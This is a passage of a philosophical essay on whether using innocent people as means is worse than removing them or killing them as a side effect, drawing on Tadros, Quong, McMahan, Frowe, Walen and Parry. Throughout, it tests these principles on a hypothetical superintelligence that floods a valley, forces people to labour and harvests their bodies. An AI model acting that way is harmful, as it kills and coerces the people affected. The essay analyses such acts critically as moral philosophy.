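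That can't be right, because the workman's body does nothing to save the five, who would still live if he jumped clear. It is hard to believe that the engineer needs a stronger justification than he would have needed in dry weather. Lazar's defenders could consider only the workman's absence at the moment of the act. By then the plough has been through, and the engineer would do just as well if the workman had gone home. This change resolves the snow case but not the sandbag case.

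The case would be harder if a safety rule kept the side track open only while the workman was on it. His presence would then help the engineer when the trolley turned, although the engineer would still not need anything to happen to him.

The distinction affects what we need to know about a superintelligence's plan. Suppose that in the flood case a government had built the only road to the site for the people in the lower valley. The machine would then have its opportunity because of them. On Tadros's view, it still wouldn't be using them when it drowned them, and their deaths would remain a side effect. The case would be less clear if the inhabitants had built the road themselves, and under Quong's version of the means principle, what people own is relevant to whether they are being used.

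Tadros also argues, against Lazar, that even if using people requires a better reason than removing them, it doesn't follow that using them is worse when the agent has no good reason at all. He doubts that it is. He also argues that killing people to stop them achieving a valuable aim for which they have made great sacrifices wrongs them especially gravely, as when the Nazis killed Allied soldiers. If the superintelligence's project were a terrible mistake, and the guards in the valley had risked their lives to prevent it, killing them could be at least as grave a wrong as working their neighbours to death.

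### Do victims have to share the goal?

Alexander (2012), in *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?*, argues that Tadros fails to justify punishment by its effects without endorsing the use of people as means. Alexander also argues that Tadros's account of the means principle is defective.

A critic could press this charge by arguing that if we may use people whenever they owe us the sacrifice, everything depends on what they owe, and a rule against using people seems to add nothing. Tadros reasonably replies that the rule determines what the agent has to show. The engineer can justify killing the workman without showing that the workman owed anyone his life, whereas the surgeon would have to show that the patient did. Tadros also thinks that duties are easier to investigate than liability, because we already know a good deal about how people come to have them. That seems true of someone who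 hires a killer but less true of bystanders, and in *The Ends of Harm* Tadros leaves open how much bystanders owe.

Steinhoff rejects Tadros's underlying explanation. He argues that a man thrown off a bridge to stop a trolley hasn't adopted anyone's goal, because the man hasn't done anything. Tadros concedes that forcing a person to destroy herself might be especially bad. Steinhoff thinks this concession defeats the explanation, because if coercion is worse than pushing, its special badness can't also apply to pushing. He also asks whether people who are entitled to decide which ends their bodies serve aren't equally entitled to decide for which ends their bodies suffer side effects.

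Tadros's explanation requires only that the victim have a say over what others do with her body, not that she adopt a goal. A harmless case suggests that being denied that say is a separate complaint from being harmed. Suppose I lift a sleeping stranger out of a doorway to get past, or lift him into it to prop the door open. I handle him equally gently both times, and he never wakes. Using him to hold the door seems the greater liberty. The difference is small and may disappear when lives are at stake, but neither harm nor rough handling can explain it.

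Steinhoff gives two cases with higher stakes. In the first, a driver uses his car to shove an unconscious woman off a bridge so that her body will reserve a parking space below. In the second, he shoves her off because he wants to park exactly where she lies. Steinhoff sees no moral difference between them. He adds a millionaire who will save some number of starving people if the driver parks in that exact spot, and he denies that the first act would need to save more lives than the second to be justified. He calls the woman's death in the second case a side effect, but the driver can't park there unless she is moved, so the case looks more like elimination. If Steinhoff is right about these cases, using someone is sometimes no harder to justify than removing them.

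In his Sensor Trolley case, a rescuer can divert the trolley away from five people only by pointing a sensor at the body of the man on the side track, who then dies. The rescuer uses the man's body, and on Steinhoff's reading of the 2015 article, Tadros requires only that the use cause the harm. Yet diverting this trolley seems as acceptable as diverting an ordinary one. Tadros could reply that nobody has a right to stop others from pointing a harmless sensor at them, but he would then have to narrow the principle to uses that people have a right to refuse.

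In a last pair of cases, pressing a button makes a robot throw a man in front of a trolley. In the first case, the button itself stops the trolley and the robot's action is a side effect. In the second, the man's body stops the trolley. Steinhoff thinks that pressing the button to save five lives is wrong in both cases, and that it would become permissible in both at the same higher number. Unlike the usual comparison between diverting a trolley and pushing someone off a bridge, these cases keep the manner of death constant. But many people will feel that the second man has a complaint the first lacks, and Steinhoff offers only his own judgement to the contrary.

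Steinhoff also accuses Tadros of incoherence. Tadros holds that the man on the side track may not stop the engineer from diverting the trolley. If so, Steinhoff says, the man must serve the engineer's end after all, by standing still and dying. Tadros can reply that a duty not to obstruct a rescue differs from a duty to supply what it needs. The engineer needs the man's restraint only because the man is there to interfere, and could have diverted the trolley just as well if the side track had been empty. As with the hiker, the distinction then depends on how the agent would have fared alone. Tadros could instead accept that the man may resist, and keep most of his explanation of why using people is wrong.

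### What the people in the valley owe

In the valley, the exception matters most where the superintelligence forces a thousand people to build the works, and where it takes something from their bodies. It is plainly using them in the first case, and in the version of the second where it needs their living tissue. Since they haven't consented, on Tadros's view it wrongs them unless they already had an enforceable duty to give up their lives for the million.

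Nothing in the case gives them such a duty. They didn't endanger the million, as Veronica endangered Dan, or try to, as Wilma did. Like Irene, they owe what any bystander owes to strangers in danger. That could be a good deal when so many lives are at stake, and might well include some weeks of hard work. The machine might then do no wrong by requiring that work, if it had standing to enforce the duty and had first tried to persuade them.

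In a footnote to *Duty and Liability*, Tadros suggests that someone who refuses to sacrifice a finger to rescue a child may have to bear a greater harm, since he could have avoided it by doing his duty. But a thousand people who refuse to give a month's work do not plausibly owe their lives as a result.

The answer would change if the inhabitants had knowingly poisoned the water that the million drink, and the works were the only remedy. They might then owe a great deal, perhaps even their lives, and the machine could use them to secure what they owed. An unrelated crime wouldn't justify using them, because their duty has to be to serve this particular end. Nor could the machine create the duty by judging that its project was morally required. Fred owed Wayne protection because he had hired a killer, and he would have owed it even if Wayne had had no use for a shield.

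## Is using an innocent person really worse than removing one?

Quinn proposed his ranking tentatively, and Tadros gives a better explanation of why using people is wrong than of why removing them is less wrong. Philosophers have tested the ranking hardest in the literature on self-defence, where they have relied on it to explain whom an innocent person may kill to stay alive.

### The falling man and the human shield

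Suppose again that a tornado blows a man down a well towards a woman at the bottom, and that she has a ray gun that would vaporise him. If she doesn't fire, she will die, but her body will break his fall and he will survive. He is a nonresponsible threatener, someone who endangers another without being morally responsible for it. Many people think she may fire, but few think she may save herself from a javelin by pulling a bystander in front of her. Yet the falling man is as innocent as the bystander, and in both cases one innocent person dies so that another can live.

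Jonathan Quong and Helen Frowe both reply that she would only be removing the falling man, whereas she would be using the bystander. Quong's account depends more on this difference. He holds that we each have an agent-relative prerogative, a permission to give our own lives more weight than other people's, and that it can justify killing someone who still has a right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this permission is difficult to limit. It might seem to allow someone to eat a baby to avoid starving, or to trample people who block an escape route. Quong limits it with a rule against using people. If using someone were no worse than removing them, he would need another reason for protecting the bystander.

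According to McMahan, Frowe accepts in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that calling a killing eliminative answers only one objection to it. She also needs a positive reason for letting the woman fire, and she bases it on the falling man's duties. We must accept more harm to ourselves to avoid killing someone directly than to avoid endangering them in other ways. If the man could steer away from the woman by accepting a serious injury, he would have to do it, so the woman may impose that much harm on him. Killing him does more harm than that, but Frowe thinks the extra harm is small enough, compared with the loss of the woman's life, to be justified as the lesser evil. The hiker on the bridge isn't going to kill anyone, so she isn't required to accept as much harm, and Frowe agrees that the fugitive may not shake her off.

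Frowe has since moved further from Quong. In her 2026 book *Help!*, she denies that prerogatives explain the limits of our duty to rescue people. She argues that the limits come from how far we must use ourselves as a means to benefit others. If she is right about prerogatives, and they don't justify harming people either, Quong needs another reason for letting the woman fire, even if the ranking is correct.

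### Being easier to justify is not being justified

Even if using an innocent person requires a stronger justification than removing one, other things being equal, it doesn't follow that people may remove innocent threats to save their own lives.

Suppose that killing one innocent person as a side effect is justified only if it saves at least four others, removing one only if it saves at least ten, and using one only if it saves at least fifty. Quinn's ranking would then be correct, but the woman in the well would still act wrongly if she fired, because she would save only herself. To defend her, we would need a reason to think that saving one life is enough to justify removing someone.

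Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, accepts Quinn's ranking but denies that she may fire. McMahan finds the ranking plausible and also denies that she may fire. Similarly, in the valley, working a thousand people to death may be harder to justify than killing a thousand guards, but that doesn't justify killing the guards. The superintelligence would still have to show that saving a million people justifies it.

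### The hiker and the three shields

McMahan's main evidence against letting the woman fire is the hiker. Her death would be eliminative, like the falling man's, and most people think it would be wrong for the fugitive to kill her to save himself. Frowe objected that the hiker isn't really a bystander, so McMahan restated his argument without using the word:

1. It is normally wrong to remove an innocent obstructor to save one person's life, and normally wrong to kill an innocent person as a side effect of saving one.
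2. Removing a nonresponsible threatener is no easier to justify than either of these.
3. So it is normally wrong to kill a nonresponsible threatener to save one person's life.

He supports this with the three shooting cases he adapted from Saemi and Atkins. In Shield Behind, the innocent woman stands behind the murderer. In Shield in Front, the bullet passes through her first. In Obstructor, the gun is too weak to shoot through her, so the man has to shoot her out of the way.

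McMahan finds each killing harder to accept than the one before. He admits that Shield Behind isn't obviously wrong when the man is defending himself, but he thinks an impartial third party clearly may not take the shot, which would kill one innocent person to save another. In Shield in Front, her death is still a side effect, but it comes "upstream" of the rescue, on the way to saving the man's life. In Obstructor, the man also intends to hit her. The woman in the well would intend to hit the falling man too, and his death would also come before her rescue. McMahan concludes that if it is wrong to shoot even in Shield in Front, it should be wrong to fire the ray gun.

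In a fourth case, Literal Shield, the man has only a knife, so he kills the woman and hides behind her body. McMahan sets it aside because it involves using her, which he thinks is worse.

Otsuka reached the same conclusion about the falling man, but he had trouble finding the right comparison. In an earlier article, he imagined that you can stop a runaway trolley from killing you only by throwing a grenade whose blast will also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. Otsuka thought throwing it would be wrong, and no better if the person were trapped inside the trolley or if a falling person took the trolley's place. McMahan suspected that some people would accept the first killing because it is a side effect, so he suggested replacing it with a case in which killing a bystander sets off a bomb that destroys the trolley. Otsuka thinks that in this case you would be using the bystander,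 so your act could be wrong for a reason that doesn't apply to the falling man.

In a case of Judith Thomson's, a subway train is coming towards you, and the only refuge is a small alcove with someone already in it. You can force your way in, but you will crush him. Otsuka thinks that crushing him and reaching safety are a single event, just as vaporising the falling man and ending the threat are. McMahan replies that your real aim is to stay alive, and that both killings come before that. They agree that the two cases are alike and that both killings are wrong.

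Quong would say that you use the man's space in the alcove. Otsuka appeals instead to a right not to be "imposed upon", which he regards as part of each person's ownership of himself. The right covers crushing someone, but he doubts that it covers every way of getting someone out of the alcove. He thinks that if you won a fair coin toss, you would be permitted to turn a revolving platform that carried you in and the man out, even though the train would then kill him. That is hard to believe, since the man would still die and you would have put him in front of the train. But if people do have some right of this kind, they can object to being removed without claiming that anyone has used them.

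### Does the falling man owe more than the hiker?

Frowe rejects McMahan's second premise because she thinks the falling man has a stronger duty than the hiker to bear harm. McMahan answers that someone falling helplessly has no duty to avoid landing on people, because he can't avoid it. So the woman wouldn't be enforcing any duty of his by killing him.

This objection is good, but perhaps not decisive. Tadros allows people to be used for ends they would have a duty to serve if they could. Frowe could similarly ask what the falling man would have a duty to do if he could steer.

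It is harder to say how much McMahan would owe. He imagines that a villain is about to drop McMahan's unconscious body on someone, causing an injury almost as bad as death. For a price, the villain will instead drop a stranger's body on a different person, which would kill her. McMahan thinks he ought not to pay. If he is right, it can't matter very much that the harm would come from his own body. He reports that Tadros, whose work Frowe draws on, has also come to think it generally wrong to kill nonresponsible threateners.

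Frowe's duty also applies to people other than the potential victim. Suppose a passer-by could vaporise the falling man without sacrificing anything himself. Frowe thinks people must act on a lesser-evil justification when they have one, so McMahan argues that her account would require the passer-by to kill one innocent person to save another. Most people would find that much harder to accept than letting the woman defend herself.

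Frowe also argues from a series of cases. If the well were wide enough, the woman could step aside and let the man hit the ground, and nobody thinks she would have to stay where she was. It doesn't seem very different if she moves under a shield, stays under one already above her, or keeps holding a flagpole that will impale him. Frowe sees no morally important difference between any of these and firing the ray gun. But McMahan says the woman kills the man when she fires the ray gun, while in the other cases she only refuses to save him by being his cushion. That seems right about stepping aside, but less obvious about the flagpole.

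### Cases that put pressure on the ranking

These disputes mostly concern whether removal is permissible. Some of McMahan's other cases raise doubts about the ranking itself.

In one case, a falling man lands on a victim and destroys one of her vital organs. Both are unconscious. A transplant surgeon arrives a moment later and could save her by taking the man's organ, which would kill him. Had the surgeon arrived a moment earlier with a ray gun, he could have saved her by killing the man in mid-air. Many people would allow the earlier killing but not the later one. McMahan doubts that a moment's delay can matter so much, since either way the man is killed to stop his fall from killing the victim.

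McMahan compares the falling man with a villain who deliberately drives his car into someone, destroys one of the victim's organs and then crashes. A third party could permissibly have killed the villain to stop the car. McMahan thinks a surgeon may also take the villain's organ afterwards, even though that means using him. He concludes that the difference between using and removing someone doesn't matter here, so it shouldn't matter for the falling man either. He thinks a surgeon clearly may not take the falling man's organ, so he infers that nobody may kill the man in mid-air.

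The comparison is weaker than it looks because, on Tadros's view, the villain owes his victim so much that he may have lost his protection against being used. Using the falling man may therefore need a special justification that using the villain does not.

In the other case, a villain holds a gun to a man's head and orders him to kill an unconscious woman whom the villain wants dead. The man seems to be using her if he kills her to save his own life. But McMahan points out that he would have been better off if she had never been there, because the villain would have had no reason to threaten him. So perhaps the killing is eliminative. If so, it is a case of removal that most people find plainly wrong, and it adds to the evidence that we can't fully understand use by comparing the agent's position with what it would have been in the victim's absence.

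Some philosophers reject the ranking because they see no reason to believe that opportunistic killing is generally worse than eliminative killing. Even if it usually is, they argue, in some cases it seems to make no difference whether we kill a threatening person by using them or by removing them. Steinhoff's parking cases support the same conclusion. Such cases count against a ranking without exceptions, but they count less against the weaker claim that being used gives a victim an additional complaint, which other facts can cancel or outweigh.

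### Is it an insult to be removed?

Defenders of the ranking often say that using people expresses a particularly bad attitude towards them, but removing them may express a bad attitude too. Someone who wants to use you has a reason to be glad you exist, and perhaps to keep you alive for a while, whereas someone who wants you out of the way would prefer the world without you. You could reasonably find that preference as insulting as being used.

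This doesn't describe the fugitive very well, because he only wants the hiker to be somewhere else. It is a much better description of people who set out to exterminate a population. It might also describe a superintelligence whose project needed every habitable place, because people would be in its way wherever they went.

But attitudes probably can't support the ranking anyway. McMahan replies to Frowe, who emphasizes attitudes, that someone could see other people as tools and never act on it, and that actually using people in harmful ways is more seriously objectionable. He also cites Derek Parfit's point that we can harm someone as a means without treating them merely as a means. Suppose an agent kills one person to save a great many, would not have done it to save fewer, and makes a large sacrifice to ensure the death is painless. She has used her victim but still treated him as someone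 who matters. An agent who removes someone only after trying everything else could also treat the victim as someone who matters. Some agents of each kind insult their victims, but that doesn't make one kind of killing worse than the other.

### Obstacles, claims and tools

Other theories keep many of the usual verdicts but give different reasons for them. Gerhard Øverland's theory is about people he calls moral obstacles. The woman in Shield Behind is one, because she doesn't physically prevent the man from shooting but her presence gives him a moral reason not to. The workman on the side track is another, because the engineer can easily turn the trolley and only the workman's claim to his life counts against it. But the surgeon's patient isn't in anyone's way, because the five would still die if he weren't there.

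Øverland offered this as an alternative to the doctrine of double effect, and McMahan notes that Alec Walen independently developed a very similar view. Walen calls a claim restricting if respecting it would stop other people from doing something they could have done had the claimant been absent. The workman's claim against the engineer is restricting, but the patient's claim against the surgeon isn't. Walen thinks restricting claims are weaker than other claims, since otherwise someone's mere presence could mean that other people have to die.

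The hiker's claim is restricting too, because the fugitive could have crossed an empty bridge. This approach would therefore group her with the workman, not the patient. Using people would still be harder to justify than removing them, but removing them would be no worse than killing them as a side effect. It also wouldn't matter whether the fugitive shook the bridge or just ran onto it. McMahan would disagree, because he thinks killing someone is harder to justify when it is an intended means.

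The hiker might object that a stranger's need for a public bridge shouldn't weaken her claim to her own life, and the fugitive might object that he shouldn't have to die because she went for a walk. Neither is to blame, so it seems fair to give both complaints some weight. But if it is wrong to kill her to save one person, her presence on the bridge can't weaken her claim much.

Ketan Ramakrishnan keeps use at the centre of his account and says it is wrong because people are not tools. This fits the surgeon's patient and the man used as a shield against a javelin, but not the hiker, whom the fugitive treats as an obstacle rather than a tool. The account therefore supports the claim that use is especially bad, but we would need something else to explain why the hiker is so strongly protected.

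### What people say when asked

Philosophers on both sides rely on judgements about cases, so other people's judgements are worth knowing. Two sets of experiments are relevant, but neither was designed to compare using someone with removing them.

*How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (Huebner, Hauser and Pettit 2011) reports five experiments on harming someone as a means to a greater good. People were more willing to permit the harm if it didn't leave the victim worse off than he would have been anyway. Among harms of that sort, they were less willing to permit those that required direct physical contact. They also objected more if the victim faced a mechanical threat than if he faced another kind. But use and removal are both ways of harming someone as a means, so these results don't show which one people think is worse.

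*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) comes closer. The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and asked each about one story, in which a man called Joe can save five workmen from a trolley, but doing so kills another man. People rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable it would be for Joe to do this. The stories came from two experiments with different participants.

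| Experiment | What Joe does | Part the victim plays | People asked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Pushes him off a footbridge by hand to stop the trolley | Used | 154 | 3.89 |
| One | Does the same with a pole | Used | 72 | 4.15 |
| One | Drops him through a trapdoor with a switch (two versions) | Used | 242 | 5.02 and 5.14 |
| Two | Pushes him off a footbridge to reach a switch | Removed | 70 | 4.98 |
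| Two | Runs across the footbridge to the switch, knocking him off | Side effect | 70 | 6.25 |
| Two | Diverts the trolley onto a loop, where his body stops it | Used | 152 | 5.89 |
| Two | Diverts it onto a loop, where a weight behind him stops it | Side effect | 74 | 5.85 |

The two stories in which Joe has to reach a switch closely resemble McMahan's two versions of the hiker case. People thought pushing the man out of the way was much worse than knocking him off while running past (p = 0.0006). This supports Quinn's view that removing someone is harder to justify than killing them as a side effect.

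The most natural comparison of use and removal is between pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and pushing him off to reach a switch. People rated the first 3.89 and the second 4.98. Greene and colleagues suggest that the ratings may differ because Joe doesn't use the man who is in his way. Judging by the reported spread of the answers, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. But Greene and colleagues didn't test the gap, and the stories differ in other ways. In the first, the trolley runs the man over, while in the second he dies in the fall and Joe diverts the trolley. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, lists the gap among the results that their theory doesn't explain.

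The study does statistically compare one case of use with one case of removal, and the result goes the other way. People thought it more acceptable to use the man on the loop than to push a man out of the way (p = 0.004). But Joe diverts the trolley in the first case and pushes someone in the second, and the experiment was designed to measure the effect of pushing. Greene and colleagues call this personal force, meaning force that comes from the agent's own muscles, which a superintelligence doesn't have. Few people would defend personal force as a moral principle.

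People also thought it no worse when the man's body stopped the trolley on the loop than when a weight behind him did. Earlier studies had found a difference, which Greene and colleagues attribute to wording that described the victim as a "heavy object" in only one of the stories. If they are right, using someone isn't always enough to make a killing seem worse. Researchers later repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force, and its interaction with intention, affected judgements in Western countries, including the United States.

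Another of the 2009 experiments supports McMahan and Otsuka. In it, 91 people online judged a case in which a speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers only if it sheds some weight. A passenger who can't swim has to go overboard, and will drown. This is removal, since an empty seat would have been better for the rescue. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory, the average rating was 2.28 when someone pushed the passenger by hand, 2.33 when they used an oar, and 3.3 when the driver accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back. So these people tended to think it wrong to remove an innocent person even to save five others.

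In a direct test, Joe would push the same man off the same bridge in every version, with the same fall and the same five survivors. The versions would differ only in whether Joe needed the man's body on the track or needed him away from the switch.

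## Does taking someone's land, labour or matter count as using them?

In most of the cases so far, the agent either needs the victim's body or needs it out of the way. But people can also die because someone takes something they own or depend on. In the site case, the superintelligence needs the valley floor and has no use for the people who live there. It may still be using them, if taking what belongs to people counts as using them.

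### Quong's means principle

Jonathan Quong thinks it does. In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), he argues that it is wrong to harm a person in pursuit of an objective if this involves using her body or anything else over which she has "a rightful prior claim". He makes an exception if she has a duty to suffer the harm or has consented to it.

For Quong, an agent uses someone if the act could not succeed were that person and their rightful property both absent. This test is stricter than asking whether the agent would have done as well without the victim, because we must imagine the victim's possessions missing too. The agent's intentions are irrelevant to the test, whereas Tadros thinks an agent's plans determine whom the agent uses.

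The principle rests on a view about justice, which Parry sets out in *The Scope of the Means Principle*. Quong holds that justice gives each of us control over a fair share of the world, including our own bodies and the things we rightfully own. If someone takes part of my share for their own project, I lose some of that control, and Quong thinks the project's value can't count as a reason for taking it without my consent. On this view, we have to work out what belongs to each person before we can tell who is using whom.

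### Driftwood and the life jacket

Quong supports the extension to property with a pair of cases. In Driftwood, Albert and Betty are both at risk of drowning, and a nearby piece of wood can keep only one of them afloat. Albert swims faster and reaches it first, so Betty drowns. In Life Jacket, Betty is wearing a life jacket bought with her fair share of resources. Albert steals it, and she drowns. Albert seems to do nothing wrong in the first case, but in the second he does something terrible. Quong says this is because Albert uses what belongs to Betty, which Quong regards as the same type of wrong as pushing someone in front of a trolley.

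The cases show that ownership matters, but they don't quite show that the wrong lies in using the property. Suppose a rope could pull Albert to safety, but it is caught on Betty's life jacket, and he can free it only by cutting the jacket to pieces. He has no use for the jacket, and he would have escaped more easily if neither Betty nor the jacket had been there. Cutting up her jacket isn't obviously any better than stealing it. If it is no better, we could explain both cases by saying that people have a strong right not to die because someone took or destroyed what they own, and keep the word "use" for what agents do with bodies.

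### The wrench on the side track

Other cases suggest that Quong's principle covers too much. In Trolley Tool, a trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track where one man is standing, but only by using that man's wrench. Because the rescue depends on the man's property, turning the trolley is equivalent, under Quong's test, to pushing him in front of it. Most people would find it very odd that the wrench makes so much difference. Quong accepts this result, but even some philosophers who extend the principle to property try to avoid it.

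Quong's principle is harder to accept in Parry's Three-Track Trolley. The trolley will kill fifteen people unless the engineer diverts it. He can use the man's wrench to divert it onto a track where it will kill only the man, or use a tree branch that nobody owns to divert it onto another track, where it will kill three people. The principle forbids using the wrench. Using the branch is presumably permissible, because it kills three people as a side effect of saving fifteen, the same ratio as in the ordinary trolley case. To save the fifteen, the engineer would therefore have to kill three people rather than one, because the wrench is the man's property.

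A case in Walen (2021), *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology*, counts against limiting the principle to people's bodies. A doctor could save five patients with a drug, but the whole supply belongs to Bryson, who bought it because he needs all of it to stay alive. Walen thinks the doctor may not take the drug, just as one may not topple a large man in front of a trolley. That seems right. But if the principle covered only bodies, the doctor would not be using Bryson at all, and his death would look like a side effect of saving the five.

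Walen's solution starts from what he calls an agent's toolkit, the things the agent may treat as available to act with. A passer-by has no general right to operate a trolley company's switches, but the switch enters the passer-by's toolkit when five people need it to survive and the company loses very little. The same need can't put Bryson's drugs in the doctor's toolkit, because Bryson would die without them.

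For Walen, the answer depends on how tightly the owner's death is connected to the loss of the property. If the trolley hit someone other than the owner of the wrench, the owner would lose only the use of a wrench for a few minutes. His claim to the wrench is therefore weak, and the five can override it. His separate claim not to be killed is no stronger than that of any other man on a side track. But Bryson dies from losing his drugs, whatever happens to anyone else. The wrench would be like the drugs if its owner were working in an airtight suit and needed the wrench at that moment to open his oxygen tank.

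This view fits the cases better than either extreme. On this view, ownership still matters, since Betty needed the driftwood as badly as she needed her life jacket, and her claim to the jacket was all that made it wrong for Albert to take it. But ownership strongly protects an owner only where losing the property would itself do serious harm.

The difference affects the flood case. Suppose the people in the lower valley had built the only road to the site, and the superintelligence used it to get there before drowning them. Under Quong's test, the drowning would count as use, because the works couldn't go ahead without their road. On Walen's view, the loss of the road is almost irrelevant to the deaths. The superintelligence would owe them something for using the road, but would otherwise need the same justification for drowning them as if a government had built the road.

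### Using the space someone occupies

Quong also applies his principle to the space people occupy. He first made this argument in 2009, in reply to McMahan's case of the hiker on the bridge. Quong agrees with McMahan that it is wrong to kill the hiker, but denies that killing her only removes her, because she has a claim to the space she is standing in and the fugitive can't escape without taking it from her.

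To apply the counterfactual test, we imagine the hiker gone. If the bridge is intact, the fugitive gets across, but if the part she is entitled to stand on is gone too, he doesn't. He is therefore using something of hers, even though he seemed only to be removing her. The case of the man falling down the well is different because the woman at the bottom doesn't need any space that belongs to him. He is about to land in hers. So Quong can hold, as he wants to, that the woman may vaporise the falling man but the fugitive may not shake the bridge.

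The same reasoning applies to the alcove in the subway tunnel. A person who escapes the train by shoving the occupant into its path would have been glad to find the alcove empty. But Quong holds that, because the occupant was there first, the newcomer uses him by using his place.

One reply is that using someone's space is not using that person. If the man steps out of the alcove to look for the train, the alcove stops being his space, though he has lost no part of himself. He has a real claim to it, but it is more like a claim to a library seat than to an arm. The argument is also in tension with the rest of Quong's theory, which permits people to kill innocent threats partly because it would be unfair to require them to give up their own lives. Someone with a train coming towards them may find it just as hard not to take the alcove. If the difficulty of accepting death excuses or permits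 one killing, Quong needs to explain why it has no bearing on the other.

Walen now accepts something close to Quong's view of space. In his case Rescue Ahead, a man is trapped in the path of an agent who has to run him over to reach and save five others. Walen has changed his mind about this case more than once, but he now thinks the agent may not proceed, because the man has a property-like claim to the space he occupies and the agent needs to drive over it.

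Matthew Liao and Christian Barry argue that the same would then be true of the ordinary trolley case, since the man on the side track occupies some space too. Walen replies that the engineer doesn't need that space, only the short piece of track that turns the trolley away from the five, and that what lies beyond it makes no difference to the rescue. This is a good answer, and it gives a fairly clear way to tell whether an agent uses the place where a victim is.

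It also changes how Walen's theory treats the hiker. Walen originally considered what the agent could have done in the victim's absence, which grouped her with the workman on the side track. *The Restricting Claims Principle Revisited* replaces that comparison with a test of whether the victim's claim concerns property that the agent needs to use. If the hiker has a claim to her place on the bridge, the new test groups her with the surgeon's patient.

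These arguments offer a reason why people who are merely in the way deserve strong protection, which Quinn and Tadros had trouble explaining. But they imply that very few cases count as removing an innocent person, apart from those where the person poses a threat. They also put the fugitive and the surgeon in the same class again, although the surgeon needs his victim present and the fugitive needs his victim gone. It seems clearer to say that the fugitive removes the hiker and, in doing so, takes a place that was hers.

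### Do property rights come first?

The first of Parry's two objections of principle to Quong's view is that it gives property owners too much power over other people's protection from harm. On this view, the man in Three-Track Trolley who bought the wrench made it harder to justify killing him, and made it justifiable to kill the three people on the other track, who had no say in his purchase. Buying a bar of chocolate also changes what other people may do, since they may no longer eat it, but that burden is trivial compared with a change in who may be killed.

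The second objection is about inequality. Most theories of justice allow some people to own more than others. If owning things protects people from harm, the rich are better protected than the poor, and how well the poor are protected depends partly on what the rich decide to acquire. Parry thinks this is a problem even if no trolley ever comes along, because people have an interest in their moral status, including what it is permissible to do to them.

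Parry uses these objections to challenge the idea that we can settle property rights first and then work out who is being used. He asks us to compare two worlds with the same distribution of property. In one, the means principle covers only bodies, while in the other it also covers possessions. Poorer people have these additional complaints in the second world, so a distribution that would be acceptable in the first may not be acceptable there. Justice might require more equal holdings or weaker property rights. For example, owners might have no right to withhold a wrench in cases like Three-Track Trolley. So the means principle helps to determine what people rightfully own, as well as the other way round.

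None of this depends on bodies being special. Parry imagines a world where people can pay to enlarge their bodies, and the rich are many times the size of the poor. In that world, a rule against using people's bodies would face the same complaints, and we might have to revise our ideas about bodily rights. In reality, our bodies are roughly equal in size, and we have little control over how much space they take up.

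Parry finds further evidence in cases where an agent lets someone come to harm. Quong's principle covers a failure to help only if the victim already had a right to be helped. In Icy Trolley, a trolley will paralyse five people unless something slows it. Billy has slipped on the ice and is sliding into its path. Sarah could easily stop him, but she lets him slide so that his body will slow the trolley, and he is paralysed. Parry thinks letting Billy slide is about as bad as pushing him.

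But it is hard to explain on Quong's view why Billy would have a right to be rescued. If Billy and the five had been threatened by separate trolleys, and Sarah could have stopped only one, she could have saved the five without wronging him. The only relevant difference in Icy Trolley is that she saves them by means of Billy's body. So Billy seems to have a right to be rescued because Sarah would otherwise be using him, whereas Quong proposes the opposite order of explanation.

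Ketan Ramakrishnan describes a case that challenges the counterfactual test. Archibald and five other people have a deadly virus. Waldo has enough medicine for the five or for Archibald, who needs all of it. Archibald's legs are holding open the door to the room where the five are lying, and Waldo couldn't reach them if Archibald weren't there. Surely Waldo may treat the five. Quong can say that Waldo only fails to save Archibald and doesn't harm him, but Sarah also only fails to save Billy. In both cases the five couldn't be saved if the one person weren't there, yet only Sarah seems to use anyone. Parry concludes that the test needs a finer causal distinction.

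The arguments against Quong's version seem stronger than those for it, at least where the property has little to do with how the victim dies. But Bryson's drugs make it hard to return fully to a principle that covers only bodies. Both versions are therefore worth applying to the valley to see where their results differ.

| What the superintelligence takes | Case in the valley | If the principle covers only bodies | If it also covers rightful property |
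|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | The forced building work, case (c) | Use | Use |
| Living tissue | The first version of case (d) | Use | Use |
| Carbon and water from bodies | The second version of case (d) | Use | Use |
| The land people live on | The site, case (b) | Removal | Use, if they have a rightful claim to it |
| Sunlight or air | A variant of the site case | Side effect | Use, if they have a prior claim to a share |

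### Labour

Forced labour is the easiest of these to classify. The machine makes the thousand people use their own bodies for its project, and it needs them alive until the work is finished. Forced labour is therefore use under both versions of the principle, regardless of who owns the valley.

The machine depends on its workers, which gives them some power over it. They can work slowly or refuse to work, and killing them all would end the project. The people in the site case have no such power, because the machine doesn't need them alive. Someone who is useful to the machine may be wronged more gravely, but can also be safer because of it.

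A machine could also obtain labour without touching anyone. Suppose it took the valley's fields and stores of grain, then offered food to anyone who would help build the works. A principle that covers only bodies would not rule out the seizure. The machine could claim that the workers had consented to the labour, but this would be a poor defence, since the machine created the hunger that made them agree. The wrong is easier to see under the property version, because the machine was already using the workers' property when it took the fields. We could reach the same conclusion without that version if we set a high enough standard for consent.

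### Bodies as tissue and as matter

If the machine kills people for living tissue that it can't get anywhere else, it uses them as the surgeon uses a healthy person whose organs he takes. The works couldn't run without these people, so the counterfactual test correctly counts them as used.

The test is less reliable when the machine wants only the carbon and water in people's bodies. It could have found these elsewhere with slightly more effort, so in one sense the project could have succeeded if the thousand people had never existed. The same problem arises when a man pulls a passer-by in front of him as a shield while a sandbag lies within reach. Yet both agents plainly use their victims. Quong's principle, which concerns whether the harm involves using someone's body, gives the right result in both cases, even though his test may not.

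One way to repair the test is to imagine the victims gone but keep the rest of the agent's plan unchanged. The fugitive still gets across the bridge if the hiker disappears. If the passer-by disappears and the man doesn't reach for the sandbag, the bullets hit him. If the thousand disappear and the machine doesn't look elsewhere for carbon, it has nothing to run the works on. We can then tell whether the plan the agent actually carries out depends on the victims, which is closer to what we want to know than whether the agent had another plan available.

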